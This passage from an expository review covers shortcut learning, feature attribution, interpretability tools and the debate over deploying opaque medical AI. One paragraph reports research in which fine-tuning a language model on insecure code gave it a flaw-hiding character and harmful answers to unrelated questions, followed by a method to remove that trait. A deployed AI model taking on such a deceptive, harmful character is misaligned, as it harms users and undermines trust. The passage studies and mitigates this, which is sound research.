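The simplest repair is to edit the model, as the pneumonia team could do with the asthma term in its model. With an opaque model, developers usually have to change the data or the training. After Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed a set of cues, they used the same code to sort the training texts by label and by whether each cue was present. They then retrained the models so that the cue no longer favoured one label.

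The result was checked on HANS, a test set of sentence pairs that share many words whether or not one entails the other. A model that relies on shared words does no better there than the 50% expected from guessing. The best repair raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and lowered its accuracy on the ordinary test by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa gained only about 4 points on HANS, but it started at 74.5% and stayed well ahead of BERT.

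No single repair was best in every case. For toxic comments, the researchers measured accuracy on the group of comments a model handled worst, grouping them by the identity mentioned and by whether the comment was really toxic. Retraining only BERT's last layer on balanced groups raised this accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, although the same method had not helped on HANS. The method that had done best on HANS reached only 64.7%.

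Repairs can also make some errors more common. One method wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments that mentioned an identity group as toxic when it used UNMASK's cues instead of simple word statistics, but it missed more of the toxic comments aimed at those groups. Average accuracy would hide this trade-off, so a developer has to repeat the group comparisons after a repair and look at both kinds of error.

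Hackstein and Bender use one method to find and correct shortcuts, and nobody has to name the cue the model relied on. Their program makes the smallest change to an image that flips the model's output, and an expert then labels the altered image. If the expert's answer has flipped too, the model responded to something relevant. If it hasn't, the program has found a shortcut, and the altered image goes into the training data with its correct label.

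The method was tested on images from slides of lymph nodes, 100 with tumours and 1,000 without. The F1 score, which combines the share of tumours found with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 87.8% to 92.0%. With 200 tumour images and 6,000 others, it stayed at 91.5%. These experiments used other models, trained on better data, in place of a human expert. Real pathologists would be slower and might find the artificial images hard to label.

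### Shortcuts nobody suspects

The marker swaps could be run only because somebody had thought of testing markers. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help a tester who has no such suspicion. They imagined an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. The engineer has only explanations to discover this.

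The researchers built the shortcuts themselves so that they would know the right answer in advance. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children in a dataset who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to estimate bone age from the images. Other models learned from images with a striped pattern or a blurred background.

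They then confirmed each shortcut with an intervention test. They added the cue to images that the model had not assigned to the cue's class and measured the share that it then assigned to that class. They counted a model as relying on the cue if this share was above 0.85, and as normal if the share was below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

With both kinds of model in hand, they could compare explanations in three situations:

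- The tester knows the cue. Does an explanation of the faulty model, on an image that contains the cue, point to it?
- The tester does not know the cue and has only ordinary images. Do explanations of the faulty model look any different from those of the normal one?
- The model is normal, but the image contains the cue. Does the explanation point to it anyway?

They tried four feature-attribution methods, a method that measures how much a model uses a concept the tester has defined, and one that ranks training images by their influence on an output. When the tester knew the cue, attribution and the concept method could pick out the tag and the stripes, but did worse with the blur. When the tester did not know the cue, none of the methods reliably revealed that the model relied on it. Attribution also raised false alarms by pointing to a cue the model did not use.

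A blinded study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, gave even less encouraging results. Participants saw a dog-breed model's predictions, with one of three kinds of explanation or none, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for use. Some had heard beforehand that the model might rely on irrelevant signals. No kind of explanation was effective for participants without this warning, and only the concept method helped those who had it, and only when the irrelevant signal was visible.

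This seems to conflict with the COVID-19 study, where heat maps did reveal shortcuts. The images probably explain the difference. Every hospital's X-rays in that study had markers that a heat map could highlight, and the researchers were looking for problems because the models had already failed at new hospitals. The engineer in Adebayo and colleagues' example may have only X-rays without the tag, in which case no heat map can highlight it.

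*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputed the pessimistic conclusion in the same year, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It offers a score for comparing how well explanation methods of every type do this. A good score does not show that a person with one suspect model would notice the warning, which is what the study with participants measured.

### Looking inside the network

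Both 2022 papers concern methods that mostly relate an output to parts of the input or to training examples. Newer methods search inside the network for features that nobody defined beforehand. The best known uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to represent the activity in one layer of a model as a combination of a few features out of thousands. People can often name a feature, such as "wheels" or "grass", by looking at the images that activate it most.

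Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, map how features in different layers of an image model affect one another, and call such a map a concept circuit. Their tool, a cross-layer transcoder, learns features that together approximate much of the model's computation from layer to layer. They calculate the strength of each connection from the learned weights and how often the two features are active together.

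One way to test whether the maps describe the model is to switch off the ten features most strongly connected to a class and measure the loss in accuracy. In CLIP, a widely used image model, this reduced average accuracy over 50 classes from 0.60 to 0.22, while switching off random features did not reduce it. Accuracy fell much less in another model, DINO, from 0.76 to 0.62.

Chen and colleagues suspect that a feature is a shortcut if the model connects it strongly with a class but the feature seldom appears in pictures of that class. In a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this rule picked out graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which earlier researchers had found by other means. These two examples demonstrate the method, but Chen and colleagues do not report how many shortcuts it misses or how many of its alarms are false.

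The rule also misses spurious features that consistently accompany the class. The markers in the COVID-19 study always appeared in the positive images. A method that looks for features that seldom accompany the class would have treated them as genuine signs of the disease, unless the auditor also had positive images from hospitals with other markers. Chen and colleagues combine images from three collections for this reason.

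They measured the removal of shortcuts more thoroughly on a dataset in which waterbirds usually appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land. The classifier is based on CLIP, and the hard cases are waterbirds on land.

| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Sparse autoencoder, newer variant | 0.97 | 0.56 |
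| SpLiCE, with background concepts chosen by hand | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Concept circuits | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Random features switched off | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Concept circuits gave the largest improvement, but the model did three points worse on the easy cases and still got 29% of the waterbirds on land wrong. The sparse autoencoders gained 5 and 8 points. The program found the features to switch off by comparing pictures that the researchers had already sorted by background, so it was not searching for an unknown shortcut. Chen and colleagues say that a person has to interpret the features, that their method captures the model's attention layers only indirectly, and that the maps do not fully capture cause and effect.

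In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) look for shortcuts that a language model picks up when developers train it further on a narrow task. Their main example comes from earlier work by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The model learned from the training examples both the task and the character of a programmer who deliberately hides flaws. When the training examples gave the same code an educational purpose, the harmful answers did not appear. This comparison is in effect an intervention test on the training data.

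Developers can use this method without labelling the shortcut. They take the change that the extra training made to each table of weights and find the direction in which that change was largest. If all the examples share one hidden trait while the task requires many different skills, this direction should mostly reflect the trait. The developers then train the model again from the start and block any change along that direction.

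A theorem says how closely the extracted direction matches the trait. With a large enough dataset, the match (1 is perfect) is at least

1 − 2m / (a√r),

where a is the strength of the trait's signal in training, m is the strength of the task's signal, and r is the number of roughly equal skills that make up the task. With 16 skills and a trait ten times as strong as the task, the match is at least 0.95. If the two are equally strong, the guarantee drops to 0.5, and if the task is twice as strong, it drops to zero. A faint shortcut can therefore escape, and the direction that the method blocks may then belong to the task.

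In the insecure-code case, the method removed all the harmful answers from a 32-billion-parameter model while preserving 98% of what the model had learned about the task. It cut harmful answers to about a fifth in a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, and more than halved the political drift in a model trained on financial advice from a right-leaning online forum. All three experiments involved a strong trait present throughout the training data, the condition under which the method should work according to the theorem.

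An outside auditor would need the model's weights from before and after the extra training to use the first half of this method. It would give her a direction in a table of numbers, with no label for what the direction represents. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the direction and using knowledge of the field to judge whether it is a shortcut worth removing, so someone still has to decide what the model should rely on.

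## What testing and explanation cannot establish

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that the inputs a diagnostic model relies on do not show how the disease works, however accurate the model and however faithful the explanation that lists those inputs. On their view, this holds even for a lung disease model that has predicted well at every hospital that tried it.

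Checking reliability means comparing the model's outputs with what happened to the patients, and checking faithfulness means comparing the explanation with how the model produces those outputs. Neither check examines how the disease produces its effects, so passing both cannot establish a claim about mechanism. For example, a model might accurately forecast flu admissions from sales of paper tissues, and the explanation might correctly identify those sales as the basis for the forecasts, even though tissues don't cause flu.

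Oh and Jin accept that a reliable model gives people good reason to believe its predictions. They object only to inferring a claim about the world from an accurate description of the model.

### A shortcut that holds everywhere

External validation cannot expose a shortcut that also holds at the new site, as patient positioning may have done in the COVID-19 study. Oh and Jin consider an extreme case in which radiographers position sick patients one way and healthy patients another at every hospital where anyone can test a model. Position is then a stable proxy for the disease. One model responds to signs of disease in the lungs, and another only to position.

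| Patient | Lungs | Position | Model that uses the lungs | Model that uses position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sick patient in the records | Diseased | Usual for the sick | Positive | Positive |
| Any healthy patient in the records | Healthy | Usual for the healthy | Negative | Negative |
| Produced on purpose | Diseased | Usual for the healthy | Positive | Negative |
| Produced on purpose | Healthy | Usual for the sick | Negative | Positive |

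The two models give the same output for every patient in the records. A validation study only compares outputs with outcomes, so both models must get the same score. Adding another hospital would help distinguish them only if position and disease were not perfectly correlated there, and in this example they always are.

A single sick patient in the position usual for healthy people would show which model uses position. The records contain no such patient, so someone has to create or find one. They could edit an image to add signs of disease without changing the position, or look for a ward where staff position everyone the same way. The model that uses position would give every patient on that ward the same output.

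Both methods depend on knowledge that the model and its test scores don't provide. The person editing the image must already suspect that the model relies on position, and must know what the disease looks like. The person choosing the ward must know that position is unrelated to diagnosis there. The COVID-19 researchers could call their model's response to shoulder position a fault only because they knew that shoulder position is not a sign of infection.

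Real proxies are seldom perfect, so the problem is less severe than in Oh and Jin's example. If one patient in 1,000 breaks the pattern, a validation set of 2,000 will contain about two such patients. The model that uses position will get them wrong, which lowers its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Anyone who sees only the overall score will probably miss the problem, but an auditor who already suspects position can pick out those patients and look for more like them.

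A faithful explanation can help here by showing that the model responds to position. But it would show a response to cloudy lungs in the same way, so the reader still has to know which of the two is a sign of the disease.

### Same behaviour, different workings

A model might not work as the phenomenon does even if it uses no shortcut and is right about every possible input, because different processes can produce the same results. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* describes two programs for computing factorials, such as 7! = 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. One program breaks 7! into 7 × 6!, then 6! into 6 × 5!, and so on, and multiplies only after it has reached 1. The other starts at 1 and keeps a running product. Both return 5,040, and nobody could tell from a list of inputs and outputs which program had produced the list.

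Two scientists could each have a perfectly accurate model and a perfectly faithful explanation of it, even if only one of the models happens to work as the phenomenon does. If both take their explanation as an account of the phenomenon, only one of them is right, although their evidence is equally good. Oh and Jin conclude that the correct scientist is right by luck and does not know how the phenomenon works.

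A scientist could instead build causal knowledge into the model from the start, for example by forcing it to base its diagnosis on the lungs. This can rule out shortcuts such as position. Oh and Jin reply that the knowledge comes from the scientist, not from the trained model. It is also limited to what she specifies. She knows that the model uses the lungs, but not how it turns an image of them into a diagnosis.

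The argument also applies to interpretable models, as the asthma curve showed. Scientists have often faced this difficulty before, when several theories fit the same observations, and they usually try to tell the theories apart by experiment. Oh and Jin note that scientists already do something similar with machine learning, since they would look for other evidence before publishing a mechanism that an explanation had suggested.

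### Equally accurate models that differ elsewhere

Models that agree on a test set may disagree when conditions change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the same source.

Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model. In it, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D is the average number of days for which that person stays infectious. Early on, when almost nobody is immune, the number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

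dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I.

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D, so many pairs of β and D fit them equally well. The height of the peak depends on the product R = β × D, the number of people one person infects at the start. If nearly everyone was susceptible at first, the share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R.

| β, per day | D, days | Early growth, β − 1/D | R | Infected at the peak |
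|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 15% |

Both pairs match the early data, but one predicts a peak ten times as high. The arbitrary values that training starts from can determine which pair it arrives at. Epidemiologists use other evidence to choose between the pairs, such as how long patients stay infectious and how often people meet.

Neural networks have far more parameters, so even more models can fit the same data. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting values for the last stage of training. The models' AUCs varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller number of photographs from that camera type did not seem to explain this. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration for the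 four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration for the new one. A similar experiment with skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy for one skin type varied between models by more than chance would suggest, but the researchers called that result exploratory.

Reliance on a shortcut can also vary in this way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to score how similar two sentences are. Every version's scores correlated closely with human ratings, at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then tested whether the models scored sentences about an occupation as more similar to sentences about "a woman" when more women worked in it. The correlation between these scores and real employment figures ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, although the models differed only in the random choices made during training.

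A shortcut that improves accuracy on the training data, such as relying on a chest drain, should turn up in every well-trained copy of a model. With underspecification, however, some copies may avoid a fault without losing accuracy. Developers can therefore train several copies and choose between them with an additional test, if they know which conditions to test. Underspecification also means that an audit covers only the copy examined, so somebody needs to repeat the tests if the developer retrains the model, even on the same data.

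### The limits of feature attribution

A developer might hope to tell such models apart by their feature attributions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can fail for any method with two properties:

- *Completeness:* the attributions for an output add up to the difference between that output and the average output for a reference group.
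- *Linearity:* if a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties. To see the problem, suppose a loan applicant earns $50,000 and the two people in the reference group earn $20,000 and $80,000. Three models turn income into a score as follows.

| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
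|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 (reference) | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| $45,000 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| $50,000 (applicant) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| $55,000 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| $80,000 (reference) | 8 | 6 | 7 |

Each model gives the applicant 7 points and the reference group an average of 5, so completeness requires attributing +2 to income. But if she earned $5,000 more, her score would rise under model A, fall under model B and stay the same under model C. If the models also added points for other inputs, income would still get +2 because of linearity.

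The general theorem concerns anyone who looks only at the attribution and tries to tell which of two behaviours a model has near a particular case. For example, they might ask whether the output responds to an input at all. Let sensitivity be the probability of noticing a response when there is one, and specificity the probability of finding none when there is none. Measured on the models for which the method does worst,

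specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the input must be able to take a range of values around the case in question, and the reference group must include values outside the range that the user asks about. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the case with a suitable pattern of straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption. Linear models don't, and Bilodeau and colleagues say that attribution does recover a linear model's behaviour.

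Since the theorem describes the worst case, real networks could be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tables of data and three image collections. They used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to an input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that examine only small changes to a case sometimes did much better on tables, but not on images. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate input, whereas an auditor would usually ask about a larger object such as a hospital tag.

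Some uses of SHAP remain valid despite these results. The interventional version correctly gives zero to an input that the model ignores, but an input with an attribution of zero may still have an effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival results. The theorem shows that such values cannot guarantee this.

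It is safer to change the input and run the model again. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the input. If a user tries n random values within a distance δ, the probability of detecting a change of at least ε is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and the method never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tries are enough for a probability of 92%. The cost rises steeply when several inputs change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%. A lender advising one applicant about her income needs only a few.

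### Features that nobody can name

Even if the tests work, they may show that a model relies on a feature for which people have no concept. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, compares this with the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. A model that relies on a shortcut resembles Clever Hans. In the Actually Smart Hans problem, the model relies on a feature that does predict well across the data but that researchers cannot recognise.

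Boge's evidence comes largely from physics. In a 2018 study, Chang and colleagues trained a network to find traces of a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions. They did not give the network the particle's mass, which physicists would normally calculate from the measurements. They then adjusted the data so that mass no longer separated the particle from the background. In one version of the simulation, the network then did no better than guessing. In another, this happened only after they also removed a quantity related to the angles at which other particles flew off. The network had apparently been using information about both quantities.

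Iten and colleagues trained a network to predict the motion of a pendulum and examined three units in its narrowest layer. One unit's activity matched the pendulum's damping, another's matched the spring constant in the equation of motion, and the third was barely active. The researchers could recognise these quantities because physicists already knew the equation and so knew what to compare the units with. If a network used a quantity unknown to physics, they would have nothing to compare it with.

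Both studies show networks recovering concepts that people already had. Boge argues it is a serious possibility that networks also rely on useful features unknown to science, but documents no clear case. AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that prediction can far exceed understanding. In a 2020 competition, it matched the accuracy of laboratory measurements for about two-thirds of the test cases. Biologists could use those shapes without learning why a given sequence of amino acids folds as it does.

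Domain experts who inspect a model can't judge whether a feature is a sensible input if they have no concept of it. They can test whether the feature remains predictive in new places, and perhaps learn to recognise it. In the meantime, they can't assume it is a discovery, because a texture left by one type of scanner may be just as hard to name.

### Prediction and mechanism

If the aim is only to predict, relying on a proxy does no harm as long as the proxy remains stable. A hospital could get correct diagnoses from a model that responds to how patients lie on the table, until its radiographers adopt a new procedure. To notice the change, the hospital would need to keep comparing the model's outputs with confirmed diagnoses. Changing a patient's position would not treat a lung disease, so a researcher looking for a treatment needs evidence about the disease itself to support claims about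 its mechanism.

Sullivan argues that an opaque model can still help people understand a phenomenon if there is evidence connecting the model to that phenomenon. The obstacle is *link uncertainty*, a lack of such evidence. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is an example. Two kinds of coin sit on a board, and a coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated.

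The model shows how mild preferences could segregate a city. Finding out whether they did so in a real city requires evidence about its residents, and knowing more about the computer code would not have helped. Studies in the early 1990s provided limited evidence that such preferences are one cause of segregation. Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* likewise treats machine-learning models in science as highly idealised toy models, which can be useful without resembling their targets.

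The comparison with Schelling's model has a weakness, because anyone can state and test that model's mechanism, while a neural network's mechanism has to be identified before it can be tested. *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan, 2022) assumes that interpretability methods can supply enough detail about what a model relies on. The results of Bilodeau and colleagues make that assumption risky for SHAP and similar methods. Opacity can therefore still be a problem, at least until an intervention test has confirmed what the model uses.

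How much linking evidence people should demand also depends on the consequences of a mistake. In the pneumonia project, one of Sullivan's examples, a false assumption about patients' risk at home could lead to deaths, so the researchers had reason to require strong evidence for it. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan adds that higher stakes also call for more transparency inside the model.

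*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024), which predates Oh's work with Jin, defends post-hoc explanations as legitimate scientific tools. Scientists often learn from simplified models that they know to be partly false, and Oh argues that they can use approximate explanations in the same way. In Oh's view, they should state an explanation's limits, use it to form hypotheses and test those hypotheses against the world. Oh replies to critics such as Rudin that an interpretable model is also a simplification. That is true, but a scientist using an interpretable model only has to check how well it matches the world, while one using a post-hoc explanation also has to check that the explanation matches the model.

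Oh's main case is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who used neural networks to analyse stained pancreas tissue. Much research on the disease concentrates on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied more on other hormone-producing cells and on nerve structures. The explanations also pointed to fat cells near the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells. The researchers then measured the distance between islets and fat cells directly and found it was significantly shorter in people with diabetes, after accounting for age, sex and body mass index.

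This fits the later argument with Jin, because the explanation suggested where to look and the measurements supplied the evidence. Oh acknowledges relying on a single case and having no measure of how approximate an explanation can be and still be useful. The measurements show only that the fat cells are closer. Klein and colleagues' results suggest that signals from those cells may affect how the islets work, but testing this would require an experiment on the cells themselves.

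## Arguments for and against deploying a model with unverified reliance

The available tests can miss a shortcut, so a hospital may have an opaque model that predicts well but no good evidence about which inputs it relies on. Doctors, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the hospital may use it. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications spanning six years and found no consensus on whether medical AI must be explainable, and no trend towards either side. They name the philosopher Alex John London as the leading figure among those who put accuracy first.

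### The case for deployment

London's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors rightly use treatments that work in trials, even when nobody knows how they work.
2. Medical theories often turn out to be false, so a well-tested result is usually better grounded than the theory that people offer to explain it.
3. A less accurate model harms patients through missed diagnoses and needless tests, so anyone who prefers it must point to a benefit that makes up for the harm.
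4. Being able to follow a model's workings seldom brings such a benefit, because the associations that a model learns do not reveal causes.

Therefore, doctors may use an opaque model for a particular task if tests on that task show that it does better than the alternatives.

*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) repeats London's two best-known examples of the first premise. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it helps. Breast cancer surgery illustrates the second premise. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

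To illustrate the third premise, suppose 200 of 10,000 people have a disease. A model that detects 90% of cases misses 20 of them, and one that detects 85% misses 30. A hospital that chooses the second model because its staff can interpret it owes a justification to the ten additional patients whose disease goes undetected.

London accepts unverified reliance only if the model's performance is verified, and sets strict conditions for this. Developers should test the model on several datasets that reflect the variety of real settings, then compare it with standard care in trials that measure outcomes patients care about. Hospitals should use it only for the tasks covered by those tests, and keep checking its accuracy. The pneumonia network would fail these conditions as a guide to admissions, since nobody had tested it on patients sent home.

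### Reliability without explanation

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) gives a more general account of why someone may believe an algorithm's output without understanding how the algorithm works. The account is a form of *reliabilism*, the view that a belief can be justified by the reliability of the process that produced it, even if the believer cannot explain it. On this account, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it comes from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that produces true outputs most of the time.

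People establish reliability through what Durán calls reliability indicators, which don't require tracing how the algorithm reached its output. Scientists similarly trust a microscope because they know the optics behind its design, have used it successfully before, and belong to a community that can reject a bad observation. Durán lists three kinds of indicator, and the models that detected collapsed lungs by looking for chest drains are a useful test of which problems each kind could reveal.

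| Kind of indicator | Examples | When it could expose reliance on chest drains |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Validation, benchmarks, error rates, careful handling of data | When the test includes enough patients for whom drain and diagnosis disagree |
| Scientific practice | Expert knowledge; concepts, theories and causal structure built into the algorithm | When a radiologist on the team asks how the records came about |
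| Social scrutiny | Debate, replication and testing by the wider community | When outsiders try the model on undiagnosed patients |

Indicators can also count against a system. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients overdoses of radiation. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent a disaster. An inspector could have learned all this without an explanation of any particular dose.

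Durán argues that accuracy alone does not justify belief. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people with no criminal convictions and the rest of people convicted of crimes or wanted for them. The network separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán still denies that the network's output could justify believing that somebody is a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on law and society, and the network had no connection with any theory of either.

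This makes the account less permissive than it first appears. It also brings reliabilism closer to explanation, because Durán concedes in a footnote that an explanation might have revealed that the network was ignoring scientifically relevant information.

The main difficulty is deciding which conditions a claim of reliability covers. Durán borrows a definition from the philosopher William Alston, for whom a reliable instrument "would usually deliver favorable results over an appropriate range of cases". A track record covers only the cases that have occurred. Suppose a model is right about 95% of patients when its shortcut holds and 60% when it fails. If the shortcut holds at every test hospital, the measured accuracy is 95%. If it fails for a share q of future patients, accuracy will be

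0.95 − 0.35q,

which is 88% when q is one-fifth. The test results give no way to estimate q. Somebody who knew about the shortcut could look for hospitals where it fails, but with unverified reliance nobody knows what to look for. Even if the shortcut happened to hold everywhere, the hospital would not know that it did.

Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations came close to what local doctors thought best. Agreement with local doctors is an imperfect measure of quality, because countries differ in the treatments they favour, but the American results were clearly a poor guide to how useful the system would be elsewhere.

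Durán also does not explain how to weigh one indicator against another. For example, the account does not settle whether the hospital may believe a model's outputs if the model has excellent test results but no radiologist has ever asked where its data came from.

### How a model differs from a drug

One objection that Blackman and Veerapen quote is that results from trials of models do not carry over to ordinary practice in the way people often assume drug trial results do. Aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, but the conditions in which a model is used can differ even between two hospitals in one city. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed expert ophthalmologists in training, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand meant that it could not grade many of the photographs.

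With that failure, staff could at least see which photographs had no result. A model that relies on chest drains, though, would give an ordinary-looking answer for a patient without a drain.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that such failures come from the quality of the algorithm and its training data, and that a hospital can judge both if developers are open about how they built the model. A doctor can compare a patient's age and ethnicity with those of the training patients, as they would with the patients in a drug trial. They add that a model with a sensible-looking explanation can still fail in a new place.

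The comparison works for characteristics that somebody has recorded and thinks relevant. For a drug, pharmacology narrows these down to factors such as kidney function and other medicines the patient takes. For an opaque model that reads X-rays, the relevant difference could be the style of a letter printed on the film, which a doctor would not think to compare.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) object to the drug analogy on different grounds, arguing that medicine already requires people to know something about how complex tools work. For example, only specialists may operate radiography machines, because the machines can fail in ways that hospitals want to control. They also think that ignorance of how a drug works is a problem to solve and should not serve as a precedent.

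A radiographer needs to know how the machine can go wrong, which is different from being able to explain each image. The comparison therefore supports requiring that somebody know how a model is likely to fail. A hospital could meet that requirement with an opaque model if developers had run intervention tests on it and compared groups of cases, but not if nobody had examined what the model relies on.

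Cinà and colleagues also argue that explanation can complement testing. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and often enrol patients who differ from those in ordinary practice. Developers could use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before a trial begins, which would save money and avoid exposing patients to those models.

London's second premise is a reason for caution about using explanations this way. Judging by plausibility would have led doctors to approve the old breast operations, and it might lead them to reject a model that had found a real but unfamiliar sign of disease. An implausible explanation is a good reason to test a model further, but a weak reason to abandon it without further testing.

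### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

London's third premise matters only if the opaque model is more accurate than an explainable one. In 2016, DARPA, the American defence research agency, described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability when it announced a programme on explainable AI. According to Hatherley and colleagues, Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, especially for structured data whose inputs have a natural meaning.

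Blackman and Veerapen defend a version of the trade-off with a mathematical argument. Interpretable models, I, are a subset of all possible models, M, so

highest accuracy in I ≤ highest accuracy in M.

The inequality is true, but it compares the best models that could exist, while Rudin's claim is about the models developers actually obtain. A developer must search for a good model with limited data, and a larger set of candidates contains more models that fit noise in the training data. Rudin adds that a team that can see what its model is doing can process the data better on the next attempt, and so may end up with a more accurate model.

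The loss of accuracy from using a readable model depends on the type of data. It is often small or absent for tables of named measurements. The additive models predicted pneumonia deaths and readmissions about as well as boosted trees, and Cinà and colleagues cite a readable model for predicting strokes that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods. Both comparisons date from 2015, so a team choosing a model now would have to repeat them with current methods on its own data.

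The case for using an opaque model to predict how long a transplanted liver will last is less clear. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" accuracy?*, report that neural networks have predicted this more accurately than linear models because they can capture nonlinear relationships. But additive models can capture them too, so a comparison with linear models does not show that the extra accuracy requires an opaque model.

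Additive models are of little use for images, so researchers have instead built constraints into neural networks. One design classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with typical parts learned in training. Rudin and Joanna Radin cite several studies in which such constraints reduced accuracy only slightly. But these networks are only partly interpretable. A doctor can see which patch mattered, as with a heat map, but not what the network responded to in it.

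Rudin argues against using opaque models for high-stakes decisions unless somebody has shown that no interpretable model can be as accurate. London argues that anyone who prefers the less accurate model must justify that choice. These rules conflict when nobody has searched thoroughly enough to know whether an interpretable model can match the opaque one. If an interpretable model is equally accurate, a hospital can use it and satisfy both rules. If a thorough search has shown that no interpretable model comes close, Rudin's rule permits the opaque model.

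### From accurate outputs to better care

Even a large advantage in accuracy may not help patients, because doctors have to act on the outputs. Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate model that is interpretable from the start can sometimes lead to better health than a more accurate one that doctors don't understand. In 2022 they doubted that post-hoc explanations could serve the same purpose, though Hatherley has since defended such explanations with other co-authors.

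Part of their evidence is that doctors do not always value accuracy most. Cai and colleagues found that some pathologists wanted an AI tool to be as accurate as possible. Others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas for them to judge, and did not need it to be very accurate.

Another part is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. It is most common among users who are experts in the field, have seen the algorithm make a mistake, or find it opaque. Suppose doctors working alone are right about 80% of patients, an opaque model is right about 90% and an interpretable one about 87%. Doctors always follow a model when they consult it, but they consult the opaque one for only half their patients and the interpretable one for nine-tenths. The share of correct decisions is then

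- with the opaque model, 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 80% = 85%;
- with the interpretable model, 0.9 × 87% + 0.1 × 80% = 86.3%.

London could accept this result, since a trial that measures patients' outcomes would include the effect of doctors ignoring the model. The example gives designers a reason to build a model doctors will use, even if the doctors' preference is a prejudice. It does not show that doctors are right to refuse the better model, and the model they prefer would lose its advantage if training overcame their aversion.

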